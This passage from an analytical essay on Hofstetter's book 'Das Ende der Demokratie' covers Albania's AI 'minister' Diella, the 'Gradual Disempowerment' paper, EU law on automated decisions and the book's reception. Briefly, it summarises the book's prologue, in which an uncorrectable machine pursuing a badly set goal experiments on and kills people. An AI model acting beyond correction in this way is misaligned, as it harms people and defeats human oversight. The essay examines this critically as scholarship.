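Arendt's idea of power helps explain what would be missing even if the machine produced good results. Kušar's article on *On Violence* describes power in Arendt's sense as a mutual agreement among the members of a political community that allows them to act towards a common goal. If a machine steered people individually, they might all save energy and pay their taxes on time without having agreed on anything.

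### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI minister called Diella, which appeared to be the closest thing yet to Hofstetter's artificial politician. Diella had started as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and was supposed to take charge of awarding state contracts to private firms. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". A week later, screens in parliament showed Diella delivering a message that it might not be human but was constitutional, DW reported.

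Diella was still a chatbot five months after its launch, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, quoted in Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026), saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. Rama later presented a new procurement system in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to give officials access to a virtual file on each company, drawn from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It was still "being prepared" for this, and the agency said that humans would still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wanted AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

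Diella's legal status is also more modest than its title. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the provisions about Diella in two presidential decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026 but stressed that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the judges described Diella as a program for processing data in tenders, and neither a minister nor a ministry in the legal sense. Two judges would have struck the provisions down.

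So Albania has not handed any power to a machine, and a decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. But the court found that the rules on who may become a minister and on incompatible interests do not apply to Diella, because it is not a person. That gap does no harm while Diella answers questions on a website, but it could matter once officials start signing rankings of bids that Diella has prepared. Whether those decisions are really human will depend on how often the officials depart from the ranking, which the government could count and publish.

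Kayser-Bril sees a danger that is almost the reverse of Hofstetter's. If outsiders cannot audit the software, somebody could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. Corrupt people would then make the decisions and use the machine as cover. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quoted an observer's joke: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." The suspicion is plausible, since in December 2025 a court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under measures including house arrest, as Shehu reported, in an investigation into alleged corruption in tenders. The alleged bid-rigging was still under investigation when ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) appeared in September. The allegations concern the agency's officials, not anything Diella calculated.

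People in the street now call the actor Anila Bisha by the minister's name. In December 2024 she signed a contract that let the government use her face and voice for the portal's assistant for a year. She says nobody told her the assistant would be made a minister, and she is suing for a million euros.

### The end of democracy in 2033

The foreword of Hofstetter's book sets aside speculation about runaway AI, and the prologue, in which a machine kills the Followers, is easier to reconcile with this than it seems. The machine experiments on people to keep learning, then throws them away like used laboratory animals. Somebody gave it a goal that ignored the difference between real and simulated people, and by then nobody was in a position to correct it. The catastrophe follows from the premises about goals and accountability, and does not require the machine to hate people or want power.

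The prologue is less useful, though, as an illustration of the conclusion that democracy empties out quietly while its institutions remain. In the prologue, democracy ends with a change of power in 2033, after which the new rulers expel the opposition. The archivist also speaks of propaganda and enforced conformity, so it is unclear how willingly the Followers gave up their decisions. Almost everyone would reject a machine that kills its citizens, but a Homeland that kept working, with cancer cured and everybody content, would be harder to reject.

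Hofstetter and Arendt differ on that case. Arendt thought that the more bureaucratic public life became, the more attractive violence would be, because people with grievances had nobody to take them to. She was trying to explain the student revolts of the 1960s. Hofstetter's Followers have no grievances and never revolt. If Hofstetter is right, the absence of protest would be no evidence either way about whether people still govern themselves, since people who are well governed do not riot much either.

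### A comparison with "Gradual Disempowerment"

Jan Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humanity could lose its influence without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to consider what people want. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a company that earns its money without employees can spend some of it lobbying for rules that suit it.

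Both arguments describe a gradual loss through steps that each look sensible at the time, and in both the old institutions can survive in appearance only. But in Hofstetter's account, people lose the wish and the ability to set *w*, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might know exactly which weight they want and be unable to make anyone use it. A general strike, for example, would put little pressure on a government if the country no longer needed its workers.

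Protecting people from manipulation would therefore help against Hofstetter's danger but do little about the other one. Hofstetter mentions work in her opening chapters, where she describes clickworkers who earn a few euros for online tasks, but she treats it as a matter of poverty and market power. Kulveit and colleagues also put more stress on competition than on comfort, and competition is harder to resist. Someone who dislikes the machine's advice can ignore it and put up with some inconvenience, but a small manufacturer cannot long ignore rivals that have replaced their staff with cheaper AI.

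## What Hofstetter proposed and how Germany received the book

Hofstetter saves her remedies for the last chapter, "Towards a Humane Digital Future", which fills 46 pages of the hardback, about a tenth of the text. In the foreword she promises only that the book will provide some impetus.

In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Rabe picked out three of Hofstetter's ideas: a wider right to sue machines, an end to the economy of free services, and a second, public internet for Europe. The chapter's section titles add two more. Infrastructure that the whole system depends on must be safe for fundamental rights, and lawmakers should regulate differently, with *digitales Umgebungsrecht*, roughly "digital environment law".

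### A right to sue

The right to sue addresses Hofstetter's worry that nobody is responsible for what a machine decides. If this meant suing the machine itself, it would make the problem worse, because a machine owns nothing and cannot pay damages. The European Parliament came close to this idea in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Experts in law and robotics objected in an open letter that manufacturers could use this status to escape their own liability.

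A right to sue the company behind the machine is more useful. The main difficulty is proof, since a customer denied a loan rarely knows how the model used the data.

European law already contained part of the remedy when Hofstetter wrote. A 1995 directive restricted purely automated decisions about people, and the EU kept the restriction in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted four months before she signed her foreword. The article covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may still make them if a contract requires it, the customer explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can demand that a human review the decision. The regulation also lets people sue for damages.

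For years, lenders could avoid the article by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice made this harder in a case about Schufa, Germany's best-known credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

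This gives a loan applicant much of what they need, but it is not a general right to sue over AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost loan or job. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 to let companies automate decisions about contracts even where a human could make them. That would weaken the applicant's position, although the right to a human review would remain.

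### Paying with money, and a public internet

If people paid money for online services instead of giving up their data, companies would have less reason to collect so much of it. But some people cannot afford to pay, so privacy would become something for the better off. A company can also charge its customers and still record what they do, as makers of expensive cars have done.

Meta tried something similar in November 2023, when it began offering Europeans Facebook and Instagram without advertising for about 10 euros a month. Those who did not pay had to accept personalised advertising. The Commission fined Meta 200 million euros in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, because Meta had not given users an equivalent version that used less of their data. EU law thus tries to reduce the data that free services use, rather than end free services as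 Hofstetter wanted.

The public internet would address private control over the places where people get information and talk to one another. It's the most expensive of the five ideas and the vaguest in Rabe's summary. Companies hold power mainly through the search engines and social networks they run on top of the existing internet, whose technical standards are already open to anyone. A second set of cables carrying the same services would therefore change little.

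A public search engine or social network would make more sense, but it would need users. France and Germany announced a European rival to Google called Quaero in 2005, but Germany left the project before it produced a search engine the public could use. If a public network succeeded, the data of millions of citizens would be within reach of governments. Public broadcasting shows that a state can fund a medium without directing it, but a broadcaster does not learn what each viewer writes to friends. Hofstetter's proposal would therefore need strong safeguards against the state as well as against Google.

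### Rules for infrastructure, and rules inside machines

Hofstetter's demand about infrastructure uses the word *systemrelevant*, which became familiar to Germans during the banking crisis. It described banks whose collapse would cause others to fail. If it also applies to platforms, a search engine that most of the country uses would have to meet duties that a small website does not.

The legal difficulty is that fundamental rights in Germany primarily bind the state. Citizens can invoke them directly against police who read their letters, but against a company only indirectly, through the way courts interpret ordinary law. Companies also have fundamental rights, and users' rights conflict with each other. One user who wants protection from lies about an election may want the platform to delete a post that another has a right to publish.

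The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 takes a similar approach. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, public debate and elections. How well this works depends largely on how honestly companies describe their own risks. Outside auditors and the Commission check the results.

*Umgebungsrecht* is not an established term in German law. The closest term is "ambient law", which the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt uses for legal protection built into the technology itself. A written statute requires a company to delete data after 30 days, whereas a system designed on this principle would delete them automatically. Hofstetter's warning that developers must build socially beneficial rules into their machines fits this meaning. If this is what she means, the proposal addresses the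 slowness of law, because an authority that investigates after the fact will always be behind a system that changes overnight.

But built-in rules are rigid. A driver can break the speed limit to get an injured child to hospital and explain it to the police later, but not if the car itself enforces the limit. The EU made speed assistance compulsory in new cars but left room for such cases by letting drivers override it. Programmers would also have to settle in advance questions that lawyers argue about for years, such as whether a use of data is "necessary".

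Hofstetter's proposal can conflict with her own criticism. Rules that stop machines from collecting data protect citizens, but the same principle could also be used to restrict what citizens do, which would steer them through their surroundings as she accuses others of doing. The GDPR applies the principle to machines. Its Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and to set defaults that use only the data they need.

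### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two bans that match the fears in the Digital Manifesto more closely than any of these five proposals do. Both have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most duties for "high-risk" AI but left the bans unchanged. The similarity to the manifesto is not evidence that Helbing and colleagues, including Hofstetter, influenced the law.

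One ban concerns manipulation, and its conditions are strict:

- The AI system has to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably.
- People have to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision has to cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate and supplies facts would hardly meet the EU AI Act's conditions for banned manipulation, even if it swayed many voters. It would probably count as lawful persuasion, which the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish from manipulation. A chatbot that supplies invented facts is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether its makers intended the deception and whether a vote based on false information is a significant harm. Systems built to influence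 elections are on the act's high-risk list, so they are legal but subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight.

The other ban covers social scoring by companies as well as the state. It forbids rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The score Helbing and colleagues described, in which a person's web browsing affects their right to travel, would be a clear case. A car insurer may still charge reckless drivers more, because the data and the penalty belong to the same area.

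Neither ban would be broken if millions of people freely asked an honest assistant which party to choose and, for convenience, did what it recommended. Yet this is closer to the old woman's story than anything the act forbids. A law could hardly prevent it without telling citizens how to make up their minds.

### Rabe's review

Rabe met Hofstetter at the Frankfurt Book Fair, where she was going from interview to interview with a film crew from the broadcaster Arte. His article of 22 October 2016 is therefore a portrait as well as a review. He at first thought the book's dedication to the European Parliament immodest, but then found Hofstetter not at all a megalomaniac alarmist and, given her message, almost irritatingly calm.

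Rabe called *Das Ende der Demokratie* a very good book that puts you in a very bad mood. The publisher's advertising for the 2018 Hofstetter paperback quotes only "a very good book". Rabe found her account depressing because it was sober and precise. He wrote that the technologists' hubris and the masses' obvious indifference could make a reader despair a little of whether digitalisation can still be turned to good. He added that a reader would want to take the book to the European Parliament in person.

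Hofstetter did not despair. Rabe attributed to her an "almost touching" trust in European politics, which he linked to the tax case against Apple. In August 2016 the Commission had ordered Ireland to collect up to 13 billion euros in back taxes from the company. Rabe's irony seemed justified in 2020, when a lower EU court annulled the order, but the Court of Justice restored it in September 2024. Her trust proved reasonable in this case, though the final ruling came eight years after the order, a long time in such a fast-changing industry.

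Rabe wrote that at some point in the book Hofstetter's proposals no longer seem as crazy as they sound in a short summary. This is friendly but well short of an endorsement. He did not ask whether a good forecast gives anyone control over people, and he did not mention Scott, Ai or the simulations, so his praise is for her diagnosis and the way she presents it.

Other reviews, including critical ones, are hard to find. One article from a book fair cannot show how the German press judged the book, let alone whether it influenced anyone.

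### What scholars did with it

Wolfgang Hesse, a computer scientist in Munich, shared Hofstetter's alarm but made little use of her book. In the article that the Kosinski example comes from, he quotes one sentence of the book's blurb and says it raises questions about whether politics still comes before business and technology, and whether democracy can survive. He then answers them mainly by drawing on three other authors.

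Hesse could do without Hofstetter because she was one of several authors in the German debate who said similar things at about the same time. The sociologist Harald Welzer wrote in *Die smarte Diktatur* (2016) that the dissolution of democracy takes place within democracy, which is very nearly her conclusion. Colin Crouch, the British sociologist known for the term "post-democracy", described elections that continue as a spectacle while business leaders and their lobbyists decide behind closed doors. Following Crouch, Hesse adds that automated ratings are only pseudo-rational, because the dominant companies choose the criteria. Thomas Wagner, in *Robokratie* (2015), saw the real danger in people giving themselves up rather than in robots seizing power. Hofstetter added an engineer's account of the control loop, which Hesse does not discuss.

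His remedies also differ from hers. He puts education in critical thinking first and wants every young person to read Orwell, Huxley and Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who became a critic of his own field. He would also break up monopolies that are incompatible with democracy and have an ethics council oversee research funding. His more worrying proposal is that the state check whether private universities and think tanks are compatible with democratic principles and close them if necessary. A government could use this power to shut down institutions that criticize it. Hofstetter's wider right to sue is safer in this respect because it gives the power to citizens.

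The most pointed scholarly comment on the book is in a footnote to *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation* (2021), a chapter by the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski and the political scientist Thorsten Thiel in a volume from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. Rostalski and Thiel observe that the debate about AI and democracy has concentrated on how digital media polarise people and make them easier to manipulate, and on the power of the platform companies. Both subjects were already familiar from the older debate about digitalisation. They name Hofstetter's book as an example of transferring these older claims directly to AI, along with a book by Paul Nemitz and Matthias Pfeffer and an essay by Antje von Ungern-Sternberg.

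The critics argue that this approach misses what is new about AI, though they do not call the claims false. In their view, people overestimate AI when they believe talk of autonomous intelligence and treat it as something outside society and potentially superior to it. People also underestimate AI when they expect it to stay within a few narrow uses. The critics consider it important that AI gradually changes everyday behaviour, as people get used to suggestions calculated from their own past and come to trust probabilities more than general rules. The remark about overestimation does not name Hofstetter, but it fits the infallible machine in her prologue rather well.

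The criticism is fair to much of what she writes about smartphones and Google. Her best defence is Ai, because a machine that sets a country's policy is neither a social network nor a monopoly, and the older debate about the internet hardly addressed who gives such a machine its goal. Rostalski and Thiel also take the possibility seriously. They expect some people to regard government by data and forecasts as a better route to the common good, and to see debate, party competition and slow legislation as old-fashioned by comparison. They even find it plausible that AI could make up for some weaknesses of democracy, for instance on long-term problems such as climate change. For that reason, they insist that calculation must not become the only acceptable way to decide.

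Rostalski and Thiel also make an argument about convenience that is close to Hofstetter's but more exact. They note that people who let an AI act for them have not, strictly speaking, handed over the decision, because they made a "general decision" at the start. But they do lose the freedom to depart from it in individual cases. People who do this often enough may lose skills and eventually the sense of being the author of their own life. Rostalski and Thiel then claim that someone who no longer takes authorship of their own life will have no interest in the community's affairs either. They offer no evidence for this, and it seems too strong, since someone who lets an app choose their music, route and dinner can still be angry about the closure of the local swimming pool.

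The two sides differ most over what citizens should do. Hofstetter told Rabe that individuals should accept more inconvenience. She used an old mobile phone that could only make calls and send text messages, stayed off Facebook, avoided search engines where she could and connected no household appliances to the internet. Rostalski and Thiel consider critical awareness useful but insufficient, and want people to use technology actively and playfully for their own ends, as users have done with the hashtag. They also want AI to stay recognisable as AI and to show that a political decision could have gone another way. Hofstetter's advice protects the person who follows it, but few people with a job and children could live like that. Rostalski and Thiel's advice is easier to follow but leaves the data collection largely as it is.

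### Later positions

Institutions continued to seek Hofstetter's advice. A 2024 profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA lists her as a member of Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board, the ethics advisory board at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, and a commission on democracy and technology at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. Deutsche Telekom's *Yvonne Hofstetter, lawyer and an essayist* lists her as a patron of an exhibition on secrecy as a social phenomenon, alongside Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who resigned as federal justice minister in 1996 over plans to let the police bug private homes.

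These positions suggest that she was respected, but they do not show that any of these institutions acted on her advice. A telecommunications company may appoint a critic to its board to hear objections early or to improve its image.
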